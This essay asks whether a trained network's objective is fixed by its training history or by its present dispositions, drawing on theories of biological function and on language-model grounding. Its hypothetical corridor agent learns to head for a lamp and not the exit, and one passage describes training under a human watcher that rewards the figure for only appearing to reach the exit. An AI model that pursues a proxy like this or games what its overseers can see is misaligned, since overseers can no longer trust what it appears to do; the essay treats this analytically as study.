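# What fixes a trained neural network's objective: its selection history or its present dispositions

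## Networks, objectives and functions: what the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a large collection of numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a measure for scoring the outputs, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. People then speak of the finished network as having an objective. They say that a network that plays Go aims to win, or that a spam filter aims to catch spam. Such statements can be based on what training selected the network for, or on what the network would now bring about in different situations. The two usually match, but when they differ, it is unclear which one fixes the objective.

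Philosophers of biology face the same difficulty with the word "function". Since the 1970s they have disagreed over whether pumping blood is the heart's function because pumping explains why past selection kept hearts (the etiological account) or because of what hearts now do in the body (the dispositional account). The debate carries over fairly naturally to networks, since training looks, at least superficially, like a kind of selection. How similar the two are depends on what training does.

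### How training sets the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a network as layers of connected nodes, called neurons after a loose resemblance to brain cells, with a weight for the strength of each connection. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, work through a toy network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. Three of its neurons stand for paws, two legs and a head of hair, and for one picture their activations (the numbers they currently hold) are 0.17, 0.98 and 0.76. To get a score for "dog", the network multiplies each activation by the weight on its connection to "dog" and adds up the results. The connection from paws has a weight of 18, so even a low activation contributes 0.17 × 18 = 3.06. The connection from two legs has a weight of 0.05 and contributes only about 0.05. The network then subtracts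 a threshold, called the bias, from each total. The threshold is 5 for "dog" and 9 for "human". Only the human total is above its threshold, so the network answers "human". Donner and colleagues warn that the labels on the neurons are a simplification. Real networks find patterns that people afterwards recognise as features, and nobody specifies in advance which ones to look for.

In the toy, the authors simply chose 18 and 0.05. In a real network such numbers usually start out random, and training moves them (the biases too, which people commonly count among the weights). The training data are examples, often paired with right answers, such as pictures with the label "dog". The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on those examples lie from the right answers, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that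 weight went up a little. Each training step, or gradient update, then moves every weight a short way against its entry in the list:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

In the notation of *Machine Learning* (2025) this is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \lambda \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $x$ for the data, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\lambda$ for the step size, a small positive number also known as the learning rate.

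A network with a single weight $w$ illustrates the rule. Its output is $w$ times its input, and its training data consist of one example, input 1 with right answer 3. The squared-error loss is then $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 1$ the loss is 4 and the gradient, $2(w-3)$, is −4, so raising $w$ would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1 the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss drops to 2.56. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3. *Machine Learning* explains why this works in general: a small step changes the loss by roughly $-\lambda|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}|^2$, which is never positive. Here that formula predicts a drop of 1.6, while the true drop is 1.44, and the approximation gets worse as the steps get longer. At a step size of 1 the weight would move from 1 to 5, exactly as far from 3 as before. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the resulting trade-off between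 steps so long that they overshoot the minimum and steps so short that training is slow.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of right answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this reward as positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. A common method estimates which small changes to the weights would raise the expected reward, then makes those changes. The training objective is the quantity that training lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward) on the training data.

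The loss is not part of the network. After training, engineers could delete the code that computed it and the network would run exactly as before. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) likewise observe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that what a network does after training no longer depends on the training objective. The weights remain, and their selection history is the causal record of the loss, data and updates that produced them.

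### Training objective, function and goal

The word "objective" can mean the training objective, the function of a network or of its parts, or a goal that the network itself pursues, and these meanings are easily confused. The training objective is rarely in doubt, because engineers wrote it down. A function is what a thing is for, and a thing can have a function without having a goal. The heart is for pumping blood, but it has no aim of its own and does not consider ways of achieving one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which human designers optimised to keep water in the bottle but which does not itself optimise for anything. In their vocabulary, the cap has a "purpose" but no "goal". They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. By that test,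 they note, an image classifier trained to a low error rate generally has a purpose but no goal.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a goal as a state that steers behaviour towards whatever would achieve it and that combines with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Habits lack this flexibility. Psychologists test for the difference by making a rewarding outcome unrewarding. In one such test, experimenters move the water in a maze after a rat has learned to run to it. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal. One could run a similar test on a trained network, and knowing its training objective would not be enough to establish the result in advance.

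Reinforcement learning encourages people to treat a network's training objective as its goal. Abel and Ho explain that the standard formalism represents an agent's goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible experience, and understands the goal as maximising some accumulation of those numbers. This is convenient for setting tasks, but the notation equates the reward with the agent's goal before anyone has looked at what a trained network does outside its training.

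An experiment in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) has a related problem. It used a classifier to try to identify, from raw weights alone, which of two sorting tasks each of up to 1,000 linear networks had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that weights do not directly encode goals, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. But the classifier was looking for the training task, which belongs with the training objective, and a linear network that sorts points into two groups is a poor candidate for having a goal by either of the standards above. The result is therefore evidence against reading training tasks off the raw weights of such models. It does not settle whether some larger network has a goal of its own, which remains in dispute.

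*Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online discussion between Ramana, Steve and John, starts from the observation, which applies here, that selecting things by some criterion may or may not produce things that have goals. Only if they have goals does the question arise of how those goals relate to the criterion.

### The corridor agent

An invented case helps keep the three apart. Engineers train a network to steer a simulated figure through branching, turning corridors. The reward is 1 if the figure reaches the exit and 0 if time runs out first. In every training corridor, a lamp hangs over the exit, simply out of the designers' habit. After many updates, the figure reaches the exit nearly every time. Then somebody builds a corridor with the lamp at the end of a side passage, well away from the exit. The figure passes the exit and walks to the lamp. In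 later corridors, too, the corridor agent walks to the lamp wherever it hangs.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a similar case in earlier work. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red always earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might head for either. The corridor agent heads for the lamp, much as this agent might head for the red objects.

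The training objective, a reward for reaching the exit, is a formula in the engineers' files, and it doesn't settle what the network's own objective is. It is natural to say that training selected the network for reaching the exit. The network has its present weights because earlier versions of them brought the figure to the exit, and the updates strengthened whatever had done so. Training never rewarded reaching a lamp as such. But it is also natural to say that the network is disposed to bring the figure to the lamp. A disposition covers what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur, so the network already had this disposition while the lamp still hung over every exit and nobody had reason to suspect it.

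Thinking of the lamp is the better way to predict the figure's next move, but an explanation of how the network became good at navigating corridors has to mention the exit. Someone interested in the prediction and someone interested in the explanation can agree about every training update and every step the figure takes. If they disagree, it is about which of these facts the phrase "its objective" refers to.

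The case as described leaves open whether the agent has a goal in the demanding sense. The network might compare routes and choose the shortest one to the lamp, or it might contain little more than a rule for turning towards the brighter side. The question about function arises either way, and it applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole. Suppose that a group of neurons becomes active when something bright comes into view. Its function could be described as finding lamps or as finding exits, and during training nobody needed to choose between these descriptions.

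### What a theory of function has to deliver

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Ramana and colleagues distinguish "why" in the sense of "how come?" from "why" in the sense of "what for?" A biologist could explain how a heart comes to be in an embryo by tracing every step of its formation, without explaining what the heart is for. A theory of function has to explain what makes an answer to "what for?" true, and in biology it has to do so without appealing to a designer's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists three demands on such a theory that have become standard.

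A theory should separate functions from accidental effects. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function. Similarly, running the corridor agent warms the processor, but warming processors is not the network's function. Walking to lamps is harder to classify. It was how the figure reached the exit during training, so it is more than a side effect like the heat, but one can still doubt that it is the network's function.

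A theory should also allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to do what it is supposed to do rather than succeeding at something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the pineal gland, which has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. A gland too damaged to secrete any can still have that function, which is why it makes sense to call it defective. Philosophers often call function "normative" for this reason, meaning only that the gland can fall short of a standard, not that anybody ought to do anything. A theory that allows for malfunction should let us say whether the corridor agent under the lamp has failed to reach the exit or has succeeded at something else.

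The remaining requirement is that a thing's function should help explain why the thing is there. Pumping blood seems to help explain why animals have hearts, but holding up glasses does not explain why people have noses. For a network, the question is why a particular weight, or a group of neurons that responds to bright things, exists and is the way it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that these demands are not universally accepted and are not strict conditions of adequacy. Some philosophers of function do without the notion of malfunction, and some think that a theory should explain what a system can do and that why its parts are there is a separate question. Failing to meet one of the three demands counts against a theory, but the failure may be justifiable.

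### Swampman

Much of the philosophical writing about function is meant to explain representation. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, usually its etiological function. It is typically used to explain why a thought is about blossoms, for example, and not about rain. The question about the corridor agent is what a whole system aims at, and answering one question does not automatically answer the other. Someone could hold that certain neurons represent lamps because of their training history, and also that the agent's objective is whatever it now tends to bring about. An argument that moves from representation to objectives therefore needs a separate defence of that step.

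The best-known thought experiment in this literature, from Donald Davidson's 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", was originally about thought and meaning. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns, out of different molecules, into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, appears to return their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles there. No one can tell the difference, but Davidson thinks there is one. He argues that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone, and that his sounds mean nothing, because he did not learn them in a setting that could have given them meaning. Davidson also does not see how Swampman could be said to have thoughts. In a footnote,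 he allows that a creature made by accident could come to think, given time to acquire a suitable causal history.

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, compares this story with a similar one she published in 1984 and applies it to function. Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing years of learning, while Millikan is more concerned with his missing evolutionary ancestry. Without that ancestry, she argues, none of his organs works properly or improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup, then on her view that is as much its function as thinking is. Ramana and colleagues lean towards granting a function to a "swamp heart", because it still pumps. The network equivalent of Swampman is an untrained duplicate, which has the corridor agent's architecture and exactly the same weights but was not produced by any training run.

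## The view that the objective is what training selected for

On the etiological account, a thing's purpose is what it was selected for in the past. The corridor agent's purpose is therefore to reach exits, because reaching exits earned the reward that shaped its weights. The agent now walks to lamps, but on this view that is a fact about its behavior, not its purpose. The philosophers who developed the account were thinking mainly of organs and tools, and the differences between their definitions start to matter when the account is applied to a set of weights.

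### Wright, Millikan and Neander

Larry Wright proposed in "Functions" (1973) that the function of X is Z when two clauses are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Holding up glasses is no function of noses, because it fails the first clause.

Let X be the group of neurons in the corridor agent that becomes active when something bright comes into view, and let Z be reaching the exit. X is "there" in the sense that its weights make it respond to brightness and turn the figure accordingly. It is there because the figure tended to reach the exit when X steered it, and the updates strengthened whatever had led to reward. The first clause therefore holds, and the second also held in the training corridors. Running X also heats the processor, but heating fails the first clause because no update ever strengthened a weight for producing heat.

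Wright's present tense causes trouble in the new corridor, where the lamp hangs in a side passage and the group leads the figure away from the exit. If the group no longer does Z, then strictly it no longer has the function. Nothing could then malfunction, because a thing would lose its function whenever it failed to perform it. Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976 that Wright's clauses also count some effects as functions when they are not. In his example, a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine gas, but breathes the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release is a consequence of the break. Releasing gas therefore satisfies Wright's clauses, though it is hardly the function of the break.

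Millikan met both difficulties by defining a thing's function by what earlier things did and requiring that it be a copy of them. "In Defense of Proper Functions" (1989), which condenses the theory of her 1984 book, defines a thing as having the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they did F. The break in the hose is not a copy of earlier breaks, so it has no proper function. A malformed heart that has never pumped is a copy of hearts that did, so its function is still to pump, even though it cannot. Most of the copies need not succeed. Very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function.

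Her notion of copying is broad. Roughly, a copy must have some of the original's features because the original had them, so that a difference in the original would have made a matching difference in the copy. Gradient updates seem to qualify, since the new weights are the old weights plus a small change. If they do, the finished brightness group descends from weaker versions of itself that brought the figure to exits.

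Millikan also recognises functions that a thing derives from whatever produced it. If a device has the function of getting F done by making things of a certain kind, those things inherit F as a function, even the first one made. The corridor agent could inherit the function of reaching exits in this way from the engineers who ran the training. Its derived function would then match what training selected for, but the two can differ. Suppose an engineer meant to reward reaching the exit but mistakenly typed in the position of a fountain somewhere else. Training would then select for reaching the fountain, while the function derived from the engineer's purpose would still be reaching the exit. On the view that the objective is what training selected for, the agent's objective would be reaching the fountain.

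In "Functions as Selected Effects" (1991), Karen Neander held that an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Taken literally, this excludes every neural network. Philosophers who extend the idea keep its structure but replace natural selection with another process. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière call the selected-effects theory the dominant view of function, and they allow selection to occur within a single individual, through learning processes that resemble natural selection. If training takes the place of natural selection, the function of the brightness group is whatever its earlier versions did that contributed to reward and so caused the updates to strengthen them, which was to bring the figure to exits.

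### Why look to the past

The account does well by the usual standards for a theory of function, such as distinguishing a part's function from its other effects. The brightness group has many effects, including warming the chip, slowing the computation slightly, and making the figure turn left in some corridors. On this account, its function is whichever effect explains why training kept the group.

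The etiological account also provides a standard that still applies when the network fails to meet it. If a faulty disk wipes half of the group's weights and the figure starts walking into walls, the group still has the function of getting the figure to exits, but now performs it badly. Someone who knew only the present behaviour could describe the network only as one that reliably walks the figure into walls. By the same standard, the walk to the lamp is also a failure to reach the exit, though people are less likely to agree about that case.

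The selection account is most useful for explaining why a network's weights have the values they do. We can explain those values by describing the training runs that ended at an exit and the updates that followed.

Another attraction of this view, specific to networks, is that a selection history is a finite record of past events, and engineers can in principle keep all of it. By contrast, a network's dispositions include a response to every corridor anyone could build, even ones with twenty lamps, no exit or a mirrored floor. A list of those responses would be endless, and nothing on it would mark one outcome as the objective.

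Some consequences of this view are harder to accept. Weights that training barely moved from their random starting values have no function, even if the rest of the network has come to depend on them. An untrained duplicate of a trained network has no functions at all. A selection history also gives the agent a function only in the sense that a bottle cap has one, which leaves open whether the agent has a goal.

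### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

All of this presupposes that training selects. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that it does in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they apply several kinds of theory, including teleosemantics, to the question of whether language models' activations represent the world. They hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. Configurations that reduce prediction error tend to stay, as traits that raise fitness do. They concede that mutations are random while training pushes weights towards lower loss, but they think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, because either optimisation process makes it meaningful to speak of a goal and of pursuing it normally or abnormally.

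To judge whether language models want anything, Goldstein and Levinstein look for stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. So they apply the selection argument to representation but do not extend it to aims. Their reply about directed change is also rather quick.

The one-weight network from earlier illustrates the difference. At a weight of 1, its loss is 4. An evolutionary search would make copies with weights of, say, 0.9 and 1.1, run both, find losses of 4.41 and 3.61, and keep the second. Gradient descent calculates from the run at 1 that a higher weight would reduce the loss, then increases the weight without making any copies, so there is never a losing variant.

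The two procedures nevertheless tend to go the same way. Suppose that a search adds a small random amount to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and keeps the change only if the loss goes down. For small changes, whether the loss goes down depends only on the part of the change that lies along the gradient. The sideways parts cancel out over many tries, so the average move is approximately

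$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}}{|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}|}$$

which points exactly where a gradient step would. Whitelam and colleagues proved a more general result in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021). In the limit of small mutations, evolving a network's weights by random mutation and selection is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent on the loss.

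The mathematics shows that gradient descent ends up where selection would have led, but not that gradient descent is selection, so it helps the etiologist less than one might expect. On an account that makes history decisive, functions depend on why each step happened, so one process may confer functions while another that follows the same path does not.

It is better to look at why each step was taken. In the earlier example, a gradient step took the weight from 1 to 1.4 before a weight of 1.4 had done anything. The weight took that value because a calculation indicated that something like it would do well, whereas Wright's first clause requires that a thing be there because of what it does. This difference mostly disappears over a long training run. A faint tendency to turn towards bright things brings the figure to a few exits, the next updates strengthen the tendency, and the stronger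 tendency brings the figure to more exits. By the end, the tendency has produced thousands of real successes, and only the change made by the last update has yet to produce any.

Reinforcement learning comes closer still to ordinary selection, because the rival behaviours actually occur during training. The corridor agent usually picks its turns partly at random while it trains, so at the same junction it goes left in some runs and right in others. The updates then make the turns from successful runs more likely, at the expense of the others.

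A separate worry is that training involves no differential reproduction. Even if each set of weights is a copy of the last in Millikan's broad sense, the copies form a single lineage with no others to outbreed. Justin Garson dropped the requirement of reproduction in "A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function" (2017). On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, or merely to its differential retention, within a population. His main examples come from the brain, where some connections between nerve cells survive and others disappear depending on what they do. The connections have no offspring, but what they do still explains why some of them remain.

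Without the requirement of reproduction, the theory might again assign a function in the case of Boorse's hose, and in many others. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has a function. Garson therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, which rocks on a beach mostly do not.

Parts of a network may also compete for retention. Suppose the corridor agent starts with a second group of neurons, which responds weakly to door frames. Both groups help a little at first, but the brightness group improves faster, and soon nearly every run ends at the exit. A common form of the update compares each run's reward with the average, so when almost all runs earn 1, the updates strengthen little and the door-frame group stays weak. It would have grown if the brightness group had not improved first. This looks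 like competition for retention, although how often it happens in real networks is an empirical question, and a group of neurons is less clearly defined than a connection between two cells.

One can also avoid the word "selection". Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in asking only whether some process stabilised a disposition because of its outcomes. Such processes include natural selection, learning from feedback, and a disposition's contribution to keeping an individual organism going. A frog snaps at little black flying things, but the snapping was stabilised because those things tended to be flies, or food. So the frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches a black pellet. Training plainly meets Shea's condition, and the dispute over populations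 becomes a dispute over how much the word "function" should imply. The corridor agent's case is roughly the same, with the lamp corresponding to the black thing and the exit to the fly, at least if we can use history to distinguish two properties that always occurred together.

### What training selects language models for

In the corridor, everybody knows which outcome the reward depended on, but people disagree about this for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Such a model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training it does this for enormous amounts of text, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then usually fine-tune the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns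 to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can refer to things outside text. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for this. A state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw no conclusion about whether such models have minds, and they do not discuss what the models aim at. But to show that the second condition holds, they have to work out what training selects for, which an etiologist about objectives also needs to know.

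Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions that prediction may serve, such as describing the world accurately. Their clearest case is fine-tuning. They argue that if judges rank a model's answers solely by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain, and updates make the higher-ranked answers more likely, training selects internal states because those states help the model get the facts right. Success then depends on how the world is, not only on patterns in text. The model may still sometimes make things up, but its states have the function of tracking the facts as long as training selected them for doing so, much as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping.

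Coelho Mollo and Millière, summarising the paper for the Brains Blog, call this their most straightforward argument and put forward the one from pre-training more tentatively. The pre-training argument starts from the observation that there are vastly more ways to describe situations than there are situations. A model could memorise the descriptions, but it would be far more efficient to track the situation and work out from it what people are likely to write. If efficiency matters, next-token prediction should favour states that track the world. Such states would be useful, but this does not prove that training finds them, so the argument needs examples where it does.

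The best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained separate classifiers to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited the activations to change the owner of a square, the model's predictions shifted to moves that suited the altered board. So the model uses these internal states, and a natural explanation is that training produced them because tracking the board helped to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are unusually tidy, and they expect pre-training on ordinary text to have this effect only in limited domains.

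They also answer an objection from Jumbly Grindrod, who finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training accounts for most of what the model can do. They reply that where a model's abilities come from is a separate question from where its standards of success come from. If that holds for representation, something similar should hold for objectives on the etiological account. A short final phase of training could change what a network is for while leaving its skills almost unchanged. It is unclear how long that phase must be. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that recent selection fixes biological functions, because traits often persist for reasons other than those for which they first spread. On his principle, the last phase of training would count for a lot.

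Williams gives the most precise account of what depends on the choice between phases. He starts from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models prompts that supplied the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular list of numbers to their activations and then answered "Warsaw". Without that addition, they would have answered "Poland". When the experimenters inserted the same list while the model was processing other countries, it pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

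Suppose, Williams says, that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Few people have heard yet, and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it keeps answering "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to give the most likely next word. Nothing inside the model has changed, and its current behavior is compatible with both descriptions of its task.

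On Williams's view, a model's training history determines its task. Pre-training updates depend on the difference between the predicted token and the actual one, so they don't select against a likely continuation for being false. A model with no further training therefore has the task of predicting probable tokens, and if Poland moved its capital, "Warsaw" would still be a success. In RLHF, people rate answers lower for being false or unhelpful, and the ratings shape the weights. A model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" would become an error as soon as the capital moved.

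Williams uses these tasks to work out what a model's internal states represent, but he doesn't extend his account to objectives. Doing so would take less argument than extending Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. Williams already derives a standard of success for the whole system from its training, and he speaks of the system's "function or goal".

The standard also affects how to score experiments. Chen and colleagues shifted two language models' activations for a city's name away from the city's real latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at identifying which country the city was in. But both models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view the experimenters should have checked whether the answers became less probable as text rather than less true. He proposes comparing cases where probability and truth diverge. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more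 often than with Canberra, so one could adjust the activations to fit either the facts or what people tend to write, and see which adjustment improves the model's success more.

### Text, raters and the world

Williams's verdict on the fine-tuned model assumes that RLHF responds to the truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes this. It accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and applies its requirement for a selection history. It concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

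An extension of the Kraków case shows why raters' beliefs are a problem. If the fine-tuning takes place in the week after the capital has moved, and the raters have missed the news, they will prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków" and the updates will strengthen the false answer. When the facts differ from what the raters believe, training strengthens the answer they believe. One could therefore say that even when the raters are right, the answer was selected because they believed it.

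Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters mostly believe Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, so the fact helps explain why training favoured that answer. Few people have ever been near enriched uranium, but the thoughts they form about it from teachers and newspapers are still about uranium. One function can also serve another. The heart keeps the animal alive by pumping blood, and a model might likewise get the facts right by matching the raters' beliefs.

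I would not call the reply decisive for objectives, since the chain does not stop at the facts.

Developers collect ratings because they want a product that people will use, so by the same reasoning one could say that fine-tuning also selects for keeping customers. An etiologist then has to say which of these selected effects is the objective, and the history alone doesn't settle that. The objection is also limited, because engineers train some models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test, where the reward doesn't depend on what a rater believes.

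*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without its states being directed at the world, at least in the case of understanding. If so, a model's skill with facts is poor evidence that training selected it for getting them right.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's use of teleosemantics. He holds that organisms achieve grounding through an encounter with the world that matters to them. He thinks even very simple minds have this connection to the world without representing anything, and that language coordinates with it but does not create it. A defender of the etiological account can grant much of this, since a heart has a function even though nothing matters to it. But if Cojocariu's view carried over from meaning to aims, it would threaten the further claim that a network has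 goals of its own.

The point about raters also applies to the corridor agent. Its reward came from a program that checked the figure's position, so training selected for reaching the exit. A person could instead watch from above and press a button whenever the figure seemed to have arrived. If the figure sometimes stopped just short of the exit, where the watcher couldn't see the gap, the watcher would still press the button and the updates would strengthen stopping there. The engineers would still describe this as a reward for reaching the exit, but training would have selected for appearing, from above, to have reached it.

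## The view that the objective is what the network is now disposed to bring about

On the dispositional account, the corridor agent's objective is to reach the lamp, because the agent now walks to the lamp wherever it hangs. A dispositional function depends only on what a thing now does or would do, not on how it came to be that way, so engineers could identify a network's function even if they had lost its training records.

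The engineers would find what the network is disposed to bring about by changing the surroundings and looking for an outcome that the behaviour keeps reaching. When they move the lamp away from the exit, the figure passes the exit. But it might just have a habit of turning left at the first junction, and the lamp happened to be on the left. So the engineers hang the lamp on the right, then block the shortest route to it and leave a longer one open. If the figure takes the longer route, that is good evidence that it is disposed to reach the lamp, because it ends up in the same place by different turns. If it walks up to the new wall and stays there, it is better described as moving towards the brightest thing in view. Such tests can't rule out every rival description, since many reward functions fit the same pattern of behaviour, but the first test already counts against the exit being the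 objective.

### The case for leaving history out

The simplest argument for this account is causal. When the figure turns right at a junction, the current image and weights cause the turn. Past updates affect it only through the weights they produced, so another network with the same weights would also turn right given the same image. If an objective is something that makes a network act as it does, it must be a present fact about the network.

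In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) imagine a world exactly like ours except that it came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Nothing in that world evolved, so on the etiological account no heart there has a function, although the hearts pump just as ours do. They doubt that a heart's function could depend on the past in this way.

It also seems that we should be able to discover a thing's function by studying the thing itself. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart drives blood round the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. An etiologist can answer that Harvey found the heart's function without knowing what made it the function, much as people recognised water before they knew any chemistry. The point has some practical importance for networks. Developers often publish a network's weights without its training data,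 so anyone can run the lamp test even though hardly anyone can consult the training history.

The argument from causes has a gap, because an objective might be a historical status that has no effects of its own. A genuine banknote has this kind of status because of who printed it, but a perfect forgery buys the same things. A dispositionalist will ask what use an objective of that kind would be, since it wouldn't help anyone predict where the figure goes next. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) makes the opposite complaint about Bigelow and Pargetter's approach, arguing that it fails to address the explanatory problem for which philosophers developed etiological theories.

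Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, tries to show that history plays no part in explaining behaviour. He argues against the view that some mental states can represent only because of natural selection. The usual counterexample is Swampman, a person created by lightning. Because that is so unlikely, Sebastián describes a procedure that current genetics would allow. A random number generator produces a string of zeros and ones. A computer translates each pair of digits into one of the four bases of DNA, a machine builds the molecules, and a technician puts them into a suitable cell. Nearly every attempt fails, but by chance one might grow into a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. He did not inherit his genome from anyone, so he lacks the ancestry that the view requires, but unlike Swampman he grows up and goes to school.

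Randoman enters a fruit shop because he thinks he has seen strawberries. They turn out to be raspberries, and he buys peaches instead. If we can explain his behaviour fully without saying that his states represent anything, we can explain ours the same way and do without representations. Otherwise, Randoman has representations without the selection history. A defender of the evolutionary view might say that Randoman has only a look-alike of representation, just as a liquid could resemble water but have a different chemical make-up. Sebastián replies that we have the look-alike states too, since we share everything with Randoman except the ancestry, and that those states are enough to explain behaviour.

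This argument applies to objectives only if people ascribe objectives to networks to explain what the networks do. If they do, whatever explains how an untrained duplicate finds lamps also explains how the trained network finds them. But Randoman is not a counterexample to an etiological account of networks, because he has learned a great deal and Sebastián leaves open whether learning can confer functions. Training a network is more like Randoman's learning than like the ancestry he lacks. The etiologist can also reply that people want to explain the network's skill as well as what it does.

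### Functions as contributions to a capacity

Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), the classic account of function without history, rejects the assumption that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. Cummins allows an exception for artefacts. The upright of a sundial is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time, but this explains its presence only by giving somebody's reason for putting it there. If the upright were really a fragment of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people had told the time by it for centuries, its function would be to tell the time, but that would not be why it was there.

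Cummins argues that a structure's function doesn't explain its presence, even if the structure evolved by natural selection. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that removes excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, though they have no excess water, and it is almost certainly present for the same reason in both. Mutation changes an organism's inherited plan, and the organism then grows whatever the plan specifies, whether or not it is useful. Selection eliminates bad plans but doesn't change the plans themselves. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues, against Cummins, that functions can help explain why even evolved structures are present.

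Whoever is right about protozoans, the argument applies poorly to networks, because a gradient update does rewrite the plan, and the update is calculated from how well the present weights performed. Cummins's reasons for setting history aside are therefore weaker for the corridor agent than for organisms, though his own proposal can stand without them.

On that proposal, functions explain what a larger system can do. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* quotes the definition, which is relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system. A part has the function of doing F if it can do F in the system and a good analysis of the system's capacity relies on that ability. One might analyse the corridor agent's capacity to reach lamps by saying that the brightness group locates the lamp, a second group registers walls, and a third turns this information into steps. Relative to this analysis, the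 function of the brightness group is to locate lamps. But one could also analyse the agent's capacity to reach exits in corridors like those used in training. Relative to that analysis, the same neurons have the function of locating exits, and Cummins's definition gives no reason to prefer either answer.

He insists that a function can outlast its usefulness. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, enabling flight would still be a function of their wings. Similarly, the brightness group would still locate lamps after lamps stopped marking exits.

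Cummins's account concerns the functions of a system's parts, and he remarks that a protozoan as a whole may have no function at all. A dispositionalist about objectives therefore has to add the claim, which Cummins doesn't make, that a network's objective is the outcome its most robust capacity brings about.

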